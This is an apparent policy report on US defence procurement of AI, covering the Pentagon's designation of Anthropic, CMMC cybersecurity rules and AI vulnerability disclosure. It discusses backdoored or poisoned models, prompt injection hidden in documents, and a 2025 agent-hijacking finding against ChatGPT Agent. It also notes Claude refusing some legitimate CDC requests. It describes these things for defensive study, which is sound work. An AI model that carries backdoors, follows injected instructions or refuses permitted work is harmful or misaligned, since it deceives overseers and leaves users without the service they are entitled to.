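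At that point the designation under section 3252 was void, but the one under section 4713 still stood. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges had delayed their September decision, but the delay did not lift the section 4713 designation, which they had declined to suspend in April. The Department can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department, but other federal agencies may still buy it.

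### Whether a dispute over permitted uses is a security risk

A supplier can restrict a military customer through the contract, the model's training or secret sabotage, and each seems to raise different issues.

A restriction in a contract does not change how the model works. If the Department had broken the terms, Claude would have worked as before, and Anthropic could at most have gone to court or refused to renew the contract. Such a restriction may be a good reason to choose another supplier, but it is hard to see how an adversary could exploit it.

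A restriction trained into the model does affect how a system works. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Katsas relied on restrictions of this kind. But the military can usually find them before deployment by testing whether the model refuses its intended tasks.

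Secret sabotage would be a supply-chain risk under either law. Research on backdoors suggests that testers could easily miss it, so the Department's fear of a poisoned update has some basis. But the same fear applies to every company that supplies it with models, and the Department offered no evidence that Anthropic had planned any sabotage. The Department's conduct also fits poorly with this fear, since on 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

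The Department's decision to keep using Claude for up to six months is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a military may need time to replace even a supplier it distrusts. The delay shows how much the Department depended on the model.

The dispute was therefore mainly about loss of supply, but the Department treated it as a security problem. The majority's reading of section 4713 makes this lawful, but the same reading could cover every commercial AI provider. All of them decide what their models will refuse, so all of them "arrange, operate, or control" their products in ways that the military might dislike. Anthropic makes this argument in its petition, saying that the reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

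The Department could have stopped buying Claude without either law. It argued in California that ordinary procurement powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor supplying its model inside another company's product. Lin replied that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include a commercial model, so the Department may have had a point, although Michael's memo did not mention it.

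### Tracing Claude through contractors' products

Hegseth announced on 27 February that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later admitted that no statute authorised such a ban. The Department's memo of 5 March was narrower but still applied to all contracts with the defence industrial base, so contractors had to find out where they used Claude.

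A contractor can easily find out whether its own software sends requests to Claude, because the software's settings and the monthly bill will show it. It is harder to find out whether a subcontractor's translation component does, because the prime contractor has to ask the subcontractor, which may have to ask its own suppliers. It may be impossible to find out whether a programmer used Claude to write part of the code two years ago, or whether someone used Claude's answers to train another model, because the finished product may show no sign of either.

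Trade associations told the California court that their members faced a "compliance crisis", with no clear guidance on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help, and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government. The associations supported Anthropic, but their complaint is consistent with the gap in record-keeping that Lugo and Davis found. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers also contacted the company with questions. At least one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

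The government eventually narrowed its position in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley, the Justice Department said that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular military project. It said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system unless the Department of War separately told them not to.

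Those assurances concerned the designation that Lin struck down, so a contractor can't safely assume that they also apply to the one under section 4713. The safest course is to record which model and version each product uses and which tools helped build it. These records would also help if an adversary poisoned a model, since the contractor would again have to find every product that contained it.

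### Replaceable models and government copies

Wei and Shu propose that military systems treat every commercial model as a replaceable part. Military-owned software would choose a model for each task, convert its answers into a common format, check them against the military's rules and record which version produced them. A human would approve any important action. They also suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

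If the brigade's model changed, the report feeds and access settings would stay the same, but someone would have to rewrite the standing instructions and test the summaries again, because two models given the same reports may leave out different things. If no approved model were available, ordinary software could sort the reports by place and time, and staff could write the summary themselves.

Software that lets an army switch between models can also concentrate risk. If every army tool sends its requests through the same connecting program, an adversary who compromises that program reaches all of them, whichever models they use. LiteLLM is a connecting program used by civilian developers, and attackers got malicious code into it twice in 2026.

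Wei and Shu also want the military to decide when a model changes and to be able to return to an earlier version. The Department already had much of this control over Claude and did not dispute that it chose when to deploy new versions. Control over updates prevents a supplier from changing a tool during an operation, but it does not reveal what the supplier put into a version before delivering it. It also does not give the military a right to use the model after a contract ends, even if the supplier cannot switch it off.

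A copy that the government owns, or one with openly published weights, would solve that last problem. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give governments the most control because no vendor can take them away. The paper, an opinionated preprint, also notes a difficulty for the United States, which is that most of the leading open reasoning models came from China as of early 2026. A government copy would become outdated, and the military would need its own specialists to maintain it. If all ten systems ran on that copy, the 2 percent chance of losing all ten would remain because they would still share one model.

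### Whether more suppliers mean more to defend

Using several suppliers reduces concentration but gives an adversary more companies to attack. Suppose the brigade's tool can run on either of two models from different suppliers, and each supplier has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both suppliers fail in the same year is 0.02², or 0.04 percent, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent.

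The relevant figure depends on the kind of failure. If a supplier goes out of business or the government bans it, the tool stops only if the other supplier's model is also unavailable, so a second supplier makes the brigade much less likely to lose the tool. The objection to adding suppliers holds only for theft. If both suppliers hold the brigade's reports, an adversary needs to break into only one of them, so a second supplier nearly doubles the risk.

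The military can avoid much of the extra risk of theft by keeping a tested copy of the second model on its own network. The second supplier then never receives the reports, so a thief who breaks into the supplier's systems gets the model but not the brigade's information. Testers still have to spend time checking the second model for tampering.

The benefit of adding suppliers shrinks quickly. A third would cut the chance that all fail from 0.04 percent to 0.0008 percent, but raise the chance that at least one fails to about 6 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the suppliers may depend on the same cloud or the same chips. The Department's agreements with eight companies for its classified networks give it a choice of suppliers, but do not by themselves enable any particular tool to switch between them. The brigade would benefit more from one spare model that staff have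 tested with the tool than from seven untested models.

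## Security rules for contractors and how compliance is checked

The Department of Defense writes security requirements into its contracts and asks companies for evidence that they meet them, because it cannot inspect every supplier's computers before it buys something. That evidence can be wrong, and a company that meets every requirement can still be hacked.

At a machine shop that makes an aircraft bracket, one rule is that staff who log in over the shop's network must enter a code from a phone or token as well as a password. The evidence of compliance might be the owner's signed statement, or a report by an outside assessor who watched staff log in. Compliance doesn't guarantee security, because an employee could still email the bracket's drawing to a thief posing as the prime contractor. The American dispute of 2026 was mostly about evidence, because the Department suspended the outside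 assessments but kept the rules.

### The clause and its 110 requirements

The main rule is DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Department's supplement to the federal purchasing regulations. It requires contractors to protect CUI on their systems and report cyber incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) explains that contractors must protect CUI by implementing SP 800-171, a list of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

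The list has 110 requirements. The Department has applied them since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. A company must, for example, give employees access only to the files they need, keep records of who logs in, wipe old disks before discarding them and scan for malicious software. It must also keep a system security plan, which describes its computers and how it meets each requirement, and a plan for meeting any requirements it does not yet meet. If it stores CUI with an outside cloud company, it must ensure that the cloud service meets a standard equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, the middle level in the government's programme for approving cloud services.

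A company scores itself out of 110. It starts with full marks and loses points for each requirement it has not met (Legal 500, *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*, 2026). More important requirements carry larger deductions, so a score can be negative. A company that met none of the requirements would lose 313 points and score −203, the lowest possible score. There is no general pass mark. The company enters its score in a Department database, and a company that had misread a requirement, or lied, could enter 110 without meeting every requirement.

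### Outside checks and too few assessors

In 2019 the Department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. The Department responded in 2020 with CMMC, which it simplified in 2024. CMMC mostly checks compliance with existing rules and adds few new ones. It has three levels, and the contract states which level a company needs.

| CMMC level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
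|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, a broad category of unpublished contract material | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company, every three years; for defence-related CUI, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI that the Department considers critical | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. Subcontractors must also submit affirmations and self-assessment results under the final rule in the Federal Register (2025).

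The Department planned to introduce CMMC over 36 months. Contracts began to require self-assessments on 10 November 2025, and outside assessments were to follow a year later. Private companies authorised by the Cyber AB would carry out the outside assessments. The Cyber AB is a private body that runs the system for the Department under a contract that pays it nothing.

There were too few assessment companies. GAO counted 92 in December 2025, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (2026) put the number of contractors needing Level 2 certification at about 80,000. Assessing all of them once every three years would require each company to complete about 290 assessments a year, or more than five a week. By the end of March 2026, the number of Level 2 certificates had reached 1,074, about 1.3 percent of the number needed, according to Secureframe's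 *CMMC News 2026* (2026). Secureframe sells CMMC compliance software, so it gains when contractors take the programme seriously, but its figures come from a public Cyber AB meeting.

GAO found that the Department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could not control the private market and would waive assessments if necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not produce more assessors and frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme. The Department agreed to plan for a shortage.

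The Department of Defense's own staff were also unprepared. CMMC depends on programme and contracting officials choosing the right level for each contract, and the CMMC office wanted about 113,000 of them to take an introductory course within a year of the launch. By September 2025, two months before the launch, 267 had taken it. GAO examined plans and training but did not measure whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches.

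According to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026), the Inspector General's office (DoD OIG) concluded in its 2025 audit that the Department had not effectively checked whether assessment companies were eligible. It recommended, among other steps, checking employment records to confirm that the certified assessors a company listed really worked there. The audit does not show that any certificate was wrong, but an outside certificate is weak evidence if nobody has checked the assessor.

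### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, suspended the outside assessments due to begin in November. According to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, she said CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs and unacceptable bureaucratic burdens", especially for small businesses. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) called the decision "a pause on a verification mechanism". The 110 requirements, the self-assessments and the yearly affirmations stayed in force.

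Davies also set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. Its members came from the White House, the Small Business Administration and the Department's own offices, including those for acquisition, intelligence and legal affairs. She declined to name them or say how many there were, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026).

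The Department asked companies for comments by 14 August. Secureframe reports that five of its seven questions were about cost and administrative burden. The Department's stated aim was to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on small, medium and non-traditional companies, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which encouraged small businesses to reply.

On 3 September an acquisition memo told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessment and keep those for self-assessment. The July memos contained much the same instruction, but the September memo gave the pause a stronger basis.

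Six days later Davies announced that the Department had received more than 1,100 responses, totalling over 10,000 pages. More than half favoured the pause and some reform, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). The responses are a poor measure of contractors' opinions because companies chose whether to reply and most of the questions invited complaints about cost. Some responses also came from groups representing many firms.

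By 27 October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Lyndon Lattie, who runs SmartCert, told a House small-business subcommittee hearing on 18 November that the task force had found clearer marking of CUI to have "the greatest potential to narrow the number of companies subject to these costs".

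A day after the hearing, Axios reported that President Trump had chosen Davies as acting national cyber director. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* said it was unclear whether she would also remain the Department's chief information officer. Davies ordered the review, but someone else may therefore decide what replaces the outside assessments.

### What small firms and assessors want

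Lattie told the subcommittee that his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix anything that would keep it from passing. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) supported the pause because the shortage of assessors was driving up the price. Its members sold the government more than $170 billion of products and services in fiscal year 2025, so they have a direct interest in rules that cost less to follow.

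The Department relied on Small Business Administration figures of about $593,800 for third-party certification and about $388,600 for a self-assessment. If the two figures are comparable, dropping the outside assessor saves about $205,000, or roughly a third of the cost. Most of the expense probably comes from meeting the requirements, which contractors already had to do. The Department's own 2021 estimates were far lower, at $4,042 to $117,768, but they covered only the assessments.

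Unclear marking raises compliance costs. If an agency sends 40 files without saying which are CUI, a careful company will protect all 40 and every computer that handles them. Prime contractors may also pass the full requirements on to subcontractors who will never see CUI. Better marking would lower costs without weakening protection, and both supporters and critics of the pause can accept it.

It would not help every company. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, told the subcommittee that she often needs specialist subcontractors for work such as heat treatment. Her customers tell her to share only the information these firms need, but she can't remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing without losing details that the heat treater uses. She asked for subcontractors to be able to ask the government directly about marking and get an answer by a set deadline.

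Witnesses also proposed secure online workspaces, where a supplier could use a drawing without building its own protected network. These would leave fewer copies for an intruder to steal. But they would also put many firms' files in one place, creating the same concentration problem as a shared AI model. Giddens also pointed out that a machinist may still need a printed drawing on the shop floor.

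The government could also subsidise contractors directly. The Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 included grants of up to $100,000 for Level 2 assessments, with a total budget of $50 million, according to Secureframe. That would pay for 500 grants at the maximum amount.

Davies said that assessors had asked how the Department would prove that contractors were following federal policy, and she conceded that "this is still something that we need to resolve". The Cyber AB described its private, market-based approach as "the converse of bureaucracy", though it supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations. The Cyber AB would lose much of its purpose if outside assessments never returned. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the Department, also opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026).

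Davies defended the pause partly by arguing that "compliance doesn't equal security," because an assessment describes one moment and threats change constantly. She is right, since the average certificate is 18 months old if assessments are spread evenly over a three-year cycle. But a Level 2 self-assessment also lasts three years, so dropping the outside assessor makes the evidence weaker without making it more recent. Her stronger criticism is that CMMC is about data and does not address how a manufacturer should keep its production line running during an attack.

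Some prime contractors check their suppliers themselves. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions asked suppliers that handle CUI to prove by 30 July that they were certified wherever the Department's contract required it. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers that report a Level 2 assessment, including a self-assessment, skip its cyber-risk questionnaire.

A survey by the security company Redspin suggests the same. MeriTalk (2026) reports that 78.2 percent of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had it at Level 2, and that 21.9 percent had delayed or slowed down. Only 23.3 percent of the prime contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin's spokesman on the survey is a lead CMMC assessor, so the company has an interest in reporting that contractors still value assessment. The sample may also have been very small, because several of the percentages would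 fit a sample of just 64. For example, 20.3 percent, the share that had paused spending on certification, is 13 out of 64, and 3.1 percent, the share that had reduced it, is 2 out of 64. The survey is better evidence that some contractors continued towards certification than that most did.

### Punishing false claims

With outside assessments suspended, the Department relies more on the threat of punishment. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A contractor that bills the Department knowing it has ignored the contract's security requirements may be making such a claim. Employees who report the contractor can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

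On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million, the largest sum in any public settlement of this kind over cybersecurity. The two firms worked on contracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and the space agency NASA. The government alleged that between January 2018 and October 2024 they:

- lacked proper system security plans for most of the period;
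- left many of the required controls undone;
- had no adequate plans to fix the gaps;
- filed a deficient self-assessment, in ILC Dover's case, or none at all, in ILC Astrospace's;
- stored sensitive engineering documents with a cloud provider without making sure that it met the required standard.

Consultants had told ILC in November 2018, and again in September 2024, that it was missing dozens of controls. The government calculated that ILC would have scored −59 in 2018, losing 169 of the 313 points that can be deducted, and 21 in 2024, losing 89. ILC did not admit liability, and the government did not allege a breach. The former head of cybersecurity, who brought the case, receives $2.35 million, about 18 percent of the settlement.

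Ten days later the Justice Department announced a $5 million settlement with the heating and ventilation supplier Johnson Controls over 25 contracts and subcontracts with four agencies, including the Department of Defense. Whistleblowers brought that case too. In June a smaller firm, LOGZONE, had agreed to pay $507,144 over two Navy contracts. Government assessors had scored it at −170, close to the minimum. The LOGZONE case supports keeping at least some government inspections, because it does not appear to have depended on a whistleblower.

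These cases give executives a reason to be honest about their scores, and the suspension did not remove that reason. But enforcement comes late. The ILC allegations go back to nearly nine years before the settlement, and a payment in 2026 would not recover a drawing stolen in 2019. Enforcement also works badly against honest mistakes, because a company is liable only if it knew its claim was false, or was reckless or wilfully blind about it.

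The threat may even discourage some companies from looking for problems. Crowell & Moring warns that a consultant's report can become evidence that a company knew about its gaps and failed to act. Fixing the gaps is the better protection, but a five-person firm may be unable to afford it.

### Britain and Canada

Britain's Ministry of Defence introduced its Defence Cyber Certification in 2025 with IASME, a company that also runs other British security schemes. The scheme has four levels, 0 to 3, and independent bodies assess suppliers against a ministry standard. The certificate covers the supplier's organisation, while CMMC covers the systems that handle government information. The British certificate can therefore be more useful for judging whether a supplier could keep working during an attack, a question Davies said CMMC neglects.

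Canada's programme looks much more like CMMC. MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026) describes three levels, with 13 controls at the lowest, 98 in the middle and more than 130 at the top. Suppliers assess themselves at the lowest level, outside bodies assess the middle level and Canada's defence department assesses the highest. Self-assessments began to appear in selected contracts in summer 2026, and outside assessments are due from spring 2027. Canada is about to start the kind of check that the United States has suspended, and its government will also need to find enough assessors. All three schemes certify suppliers' general cybersecurity, not the AI models that suppliers deliver.

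### What the requirements miss in an AI system

NIST wrote SP 800-171 to keep CUI confidential. An AI supplier also has to protect integrity, which means preventing anyone from secretly altering its data, weights or updates. Some of the 110 requirements help with both. A control that stops an intruder from opening a training data file usually stops the intruder from changing it. Ordinary access rules would also have addressed the unrevoked key behind the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM.

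But the requirements apply only to systems that handle CUI or protect those that do. A developer might keep the Department's documents on one well-defended network and train its models on another. If the training text is public and nobody has marked the weights as CUI, the company could score 110 in an assessment that leaves out its training computers. The table shows how far the requirements apply to a supplier of the brigade's summary tool.

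| Part of the supplier's work | What the 110 requirements protect | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Any CUI in the data | Whether someone planted text on a public website |
| Model weights | The file, if it sits on a system that handles CUI | Whether the model contains a backdoor |
| Model updates | The contractor's own systems, against unauthorised changes | Whether the new version still summarises every report |
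| Reports and news the model reads | CUI among the reports | Instructions hidden in the text |

Many AI suppliers may not need a CMMC level. The programme excludes contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, which the government buys in the same form as other customers. An ordinary subscription to a commercial model might qualify, while a version altered for the military probably would not. A company that labels public photographs for a model developer would also fall outside the programme if it handled no government information. Cloud approvals fill part of this gap, but the Impact Level 5 clearance of GenAI.mil's models does not cover how their developers trained them.

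Writing better rules for AI is easier than checking whether developers follow them. Nobody has a reliable test to confirm that a model has no backdoor, so rules that require developers to keep records are more practical than rules that require a model to be free of tampering. An assessor could confirm that a developer keeps a list of its data sources, or compare a delivered file of weights with a digital fingerprint that the developer took after training. Record-keeping rules would also fill the gap in records that Lugo and Davis found.

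### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress addressed part of this problem in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, enacted on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers the Department's own use of AI, and section 1513 covers its requirements for suppliers.

Section 1512 gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a security policy for AI systems and models across the Department. The policy has to cover:

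- model serialization attacks, in which a model file carries malicious code;
- model tampering and supply-chain attacks;
- data leakage;
- prompt injection and jailbreaks;
- model extraction, in which an adversary copies a model through its answers.

The policy must also include staff training and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, to protect them "against corruption and unauthorized manipulation". The section does not name data poisoning, although its wording on corruption and supply-chain attacks could cover it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but its summary seems to include material from section 1513 by mistake.

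The Secretary also had to review the Department's AI security and report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in existing protection and assess the risks from authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. Unauthorised software matters because no rule for suppliers covers staff who paste reports into a chatbot on their own phones.

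Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that Section 1513 requires a framework of cyber and physical security practices for AI, covering insider threats, data poisoning and adversarial tampering. The framework must build on NIST's publications and add to existing programmes such as CMMC. The Department must then amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host AI have to follow the practices. The rules could therefore cover a developer's training computers even if those computers never hold CUI.

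The law also requires the Department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that it will weigh them evenly. They point to a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". They urge Congress to check how carefully the Department makes the comparison.

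It is unclear whether the Department has produced the policy, the framework or the report. Section 1512 requires it to send the report to two committees but not to publish anything. Any update on section 1513, due on 16 June, would also have gone only to Congress. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still described the framework as forthcoming. Secureframe's dated list of changes to contractors' security rules, which runs to 26 August, includes no amendment for AI. This is some evidence that contractors were not yet under new AI rules by then, but little evidence about the internal policy, which the Department could have adopted without announcing it.

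On 27 October Under Secretary Emil Michael ordered a study of how commercial AI and cloud companies get security approval for classified networks. The study will consider a common approval that several parts of the Department could accept, and whether the purchasing rules suit commercial services, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. A common approval would save suppliers from repeating the same checks, but if the assessors missed a flaw, every office that relied on their approval would miss it too.

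The suspension of outside assessments complicates section 1513. If the Department adds AI practices to CMMC during the suspension, most suppliers will assess their own compliance with them. A developer would then report that it had checked its training data, and the Department would have little other evidence unless government assessors visited.

Section 1533 of the act also requires a standard method for assessing the AI models that the Department uses, due by June 2027, and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year in the Department and is no longer in research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a summary tool used only by one brigade's intelligence section would not, even if the brigade's commander relied on it every morning.

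## Why AI failures fit poorly into vulnerability disclosure

Contract rules and assessments miss some flaws, so software companies also depend on outsiders to report them. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the person who finds a flaw privately tells those who can fix it and gives them time, often 90 days, before making it public. Security researchers have refined this practice over about 30 years for mistakes in code, but many AI failures are not coding mistakes.

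### How disclosure works for ordinary software

The DoD Cyber Crime Center, which does digital forensics for the Department of Defense, has run a free and voluntary disclosure programme for contractors since 2024. A contractor chooses which of its websites and other internet-facing systems researchers may examine. Suppose the machine shop that makes aircraft brackets enrols the web page where customers check their orders. A report would go through these steps:

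1. A volunteer researcher finds that the page's search box runs any code an outsider puts into a link. Programmers call this cross-site scripting, and an attacker could use it to read a customer's orders.
2. The researcher reports the flaw to the centre and lists the steps that trigger it.
3. The centre's staff repeat the steps. If the code runs, they pass the report to the shop.
4. The shop corrects the search box, and the staff check that the code no longer runs.

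Nobody else has this search box, so nobody else needs to know, and the centre does not share findings outside the programme.

A flaw in a product that thousands of companies use takes more steps to handle. The maker, or another authorised organisation, gives the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue started in 1999, so everyone can tell which flaw a warning is about. The MITRE Corporation manages the catalogue and settles disputes. The US National Vulnerability Database adds the affected products, the type of weakness and a severity score. The maker then releases a corrected version, or patch, and publishes the flaw, and customers install the patch.

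Researchers sent the contractor programme 231 reports in 2025, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Defense Industrial Base Vulnerability Disclosure Program (DIB-VDP)* (2026). The centre found 128 actionable and recorded 128 successful fixes and 29 unsuccessful attempts. Leaked information and poor security design were the most common problems, with 21 reports each. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte* (2026) lists only eight new reports for April 2026, bringing the total since launch to 1,054.

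The disclosure programme for contractors is small for a defence industrial base that MeriTalk put at nearly 300,000 companies when it covered the programme. The pilot, which ran for a year from 2021, enrolled 41 companies. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Annual Report 2025* records 976 reports for contractors by the end of 2025, compared with 58,436 for the centre's older programme, which covers the Department's own systems.

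Estimates of the programme's benefit vary widely. *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a presentation by Kalka, the official who runs the centre's work with contractors, put the 2025 savings at about $1.3 billion, the cost of 128 data breaches at the average of $10.22 million each. The programme's own summary gives a worst case of $97.7 million. The $1.3 billion figure assumes that every flaw would otherwise have led to an average breach, which is hard to believe for flaws such as a misdirected web link.

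The programme covers only public web systems, so a fault in a vehicle detector or in the brigade's summary tool on its secret network would fall outside it.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities, failures and incidents

Suppose the program that extracts text from scanned pages for the brigade's tool drops the last line of every page. That is a bug, a fault that makes a system behave differently than its makers intended. It is also a vulnerability if an adversary could exploit it, for example by writing the important part of a letter on the last line. If the bug causes the tool to leave out an ambush warning, that is a failure. If the commander then sends a patrol into the ambush, the failure is serious enough to be an AI incident. An event is also an AI incident if someone compromises the system or the system acts outside its permitted bounds.

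A vulnerability need not be a bug. A language model that follows instructions hidden in a news story is reading text the way its developers built it to, but an adversary can still exploit it. An incident can also occur without an adversary, although security specialists often reserve the word for attacks. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on reporting AI attacks, counts only events that attacks cause. That definition is useful to a security team, but a commander needs to hear about a dangerous failure whatever caused it.

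### Where AI strains each step

#### Reporting

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system may have nowhere to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36 percent offered no way to report a flaw and only 18 percent explicitly mentioned AI risks. Even when a company accepts reports, users of an online model often cannot see which version they are using, so they cannot say which version failed.

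#### Confirming

The centre's staff can confirm the search-box flaw by repeating the researcher's steps once. One try is rarely enough to confirm a flaw in a model, because users expect a model to make some mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable.

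Suppose a vehicle detector is expected to miss 5 percent of trucks. A tester who shows it 20 trucks and sees one miss has learned almost nothing, because a working detector would miss at least one of them 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Four misses would be strong evidence of a fault, because a working detector would miss four or more less than 2 percent of the time.

That holds only if the tester chose the 20 pictures before seeing the results. Anyone who runs 1,000 pictures through a working detector can expect about 50 misses and could report only the worst four. The developer therefore has good reason to question such reports, but could also use this as an easy excuse to reject valid ones.

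#### Numbering

A CVE number identifies a flaw in a particular product, but weaknesses in models are usually more general. Bieringer and colleagues point out that an evasion attack, which alters an input so that a model misreads it, may work on almost any model. A catalogue entry for language models that follow hidden instructions would cover nearly all language models, so the brigade would learn nothing new from it. An entry for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b alone would not show whether EdgeRunner 20B, which EdgeRunner AI built from that model, has the same flaw.

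CVE's early decisions about machine learning were inconsistent. It issued a number for a weakness in a Proofpoint product that revealed enough about the product's scores for an attacker to build a copy of the model. When the security company Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector, CERT, a centre that coordinates disclosure, published a note about the flaw, but CVE did not issue a number.

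#### Scoring

A severity score is supposed to tell customers which flaws to fix first, but the severity of an AI flaw depends heavily on how the customer uses the model. Bieringer and colleagues compare a vision system that confuses red and green in a self-driving car with one that makes the same mistake while sorting apples at a supermarket checkout. The severity of a flaw in a military model can vary just as much. A 10 percent error rate is a nuisance if a truck detector counts vehicles in the Army's own car parks, but it could kill people if the detector recommends targets. The developer may not know how the Army uses the detector, and the Army may be unable to say.

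Severity scores mislead in ordinary software too. Melissa Vice, who directed the centre's disclosure work, warned in 2025 that attackers "daisy chain" minor flaws into critical ones.

#### Fixing

A flawed model, like a poisoned one, may need expensive retraining. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) add in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* that retraining may make the model worse at its ordinary work, and that a fix may not be possible. They expect organisations to leave some systems running with known vulnerabilities and reduce the danger in other ways, such as by filtering inputs.

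The developer may also be unable to fix the cause without help. If a vehicle detector misses trucks because a labelling company marked them wrongly, the labelling company has to correct its data before the developer retrains. But someone first has to trace the failure to the labels. The cause could equally lie in the developer's code or in a model the developer built on, and Bieringer and colleagues warn that proving which one may be impossible.

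#### Publishing

Publishing a software flaw is worthwhile because customers can install the patch. If there is no patch, publication helps attackers more than users, while keeping the flaw secret leaves users relying on a model they should not trust. Even when there is a patch, a brigade with a frozen copy of the model must wait for testers to approve the new version.

### Three answers

Musser and colleagues reported on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with Stanford in July 2022. The 17 authors included the chief of test and evaluation at CDAO, the Department's AI office. They knew about most of these difficulties, but the workshop participants did not think them serious enough to justify a separate system. The participants thought CVE, severity scores and coordinated disclosure were probably broad enough for many AI vulnerabilities,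 and encouraged researchers to experiment with them. They also warned organisations not to give the work to existing security teams without more training and money.

Cattell and colleagues object that vulnerability disclosure leaves out problems unrelated to security. They propose a parallel system for flaws, which they define as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. The developer would publish the intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. For example, a developer might state in the card that its malware detector misses no more than one malicious file in ten. Someone who found a flaw would submit inputs and outputs that contradict the card's claims, and software would check them. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel with access to the developer's confidential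 data.

Bieringer and colleagues go furthest, saying that any attempt to adapt existing methods is "doomed to fail". Since nearly every model has the same known weaknesses, they want reports to record which ones attackers are using. Each report would give the model's version, the origin of its data and what the customer used it for. If the model was secret, the finder would demonstrate the weakness on a public one. Where quick fixes are impossible, organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which developers could use to strengthen their next models. An independent body, preferably outside government, would keep the reports. The paper cites April 2025, when MITRE warned that its US funding for the CVE catalogue was running out.

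#### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Practice has mostly followed the workshop's advice. In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, which sometimes let it control a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked only about half the time, but OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Musser and colleagues had urged the government to help test models as well as write standards, and CAISI now helps test them.

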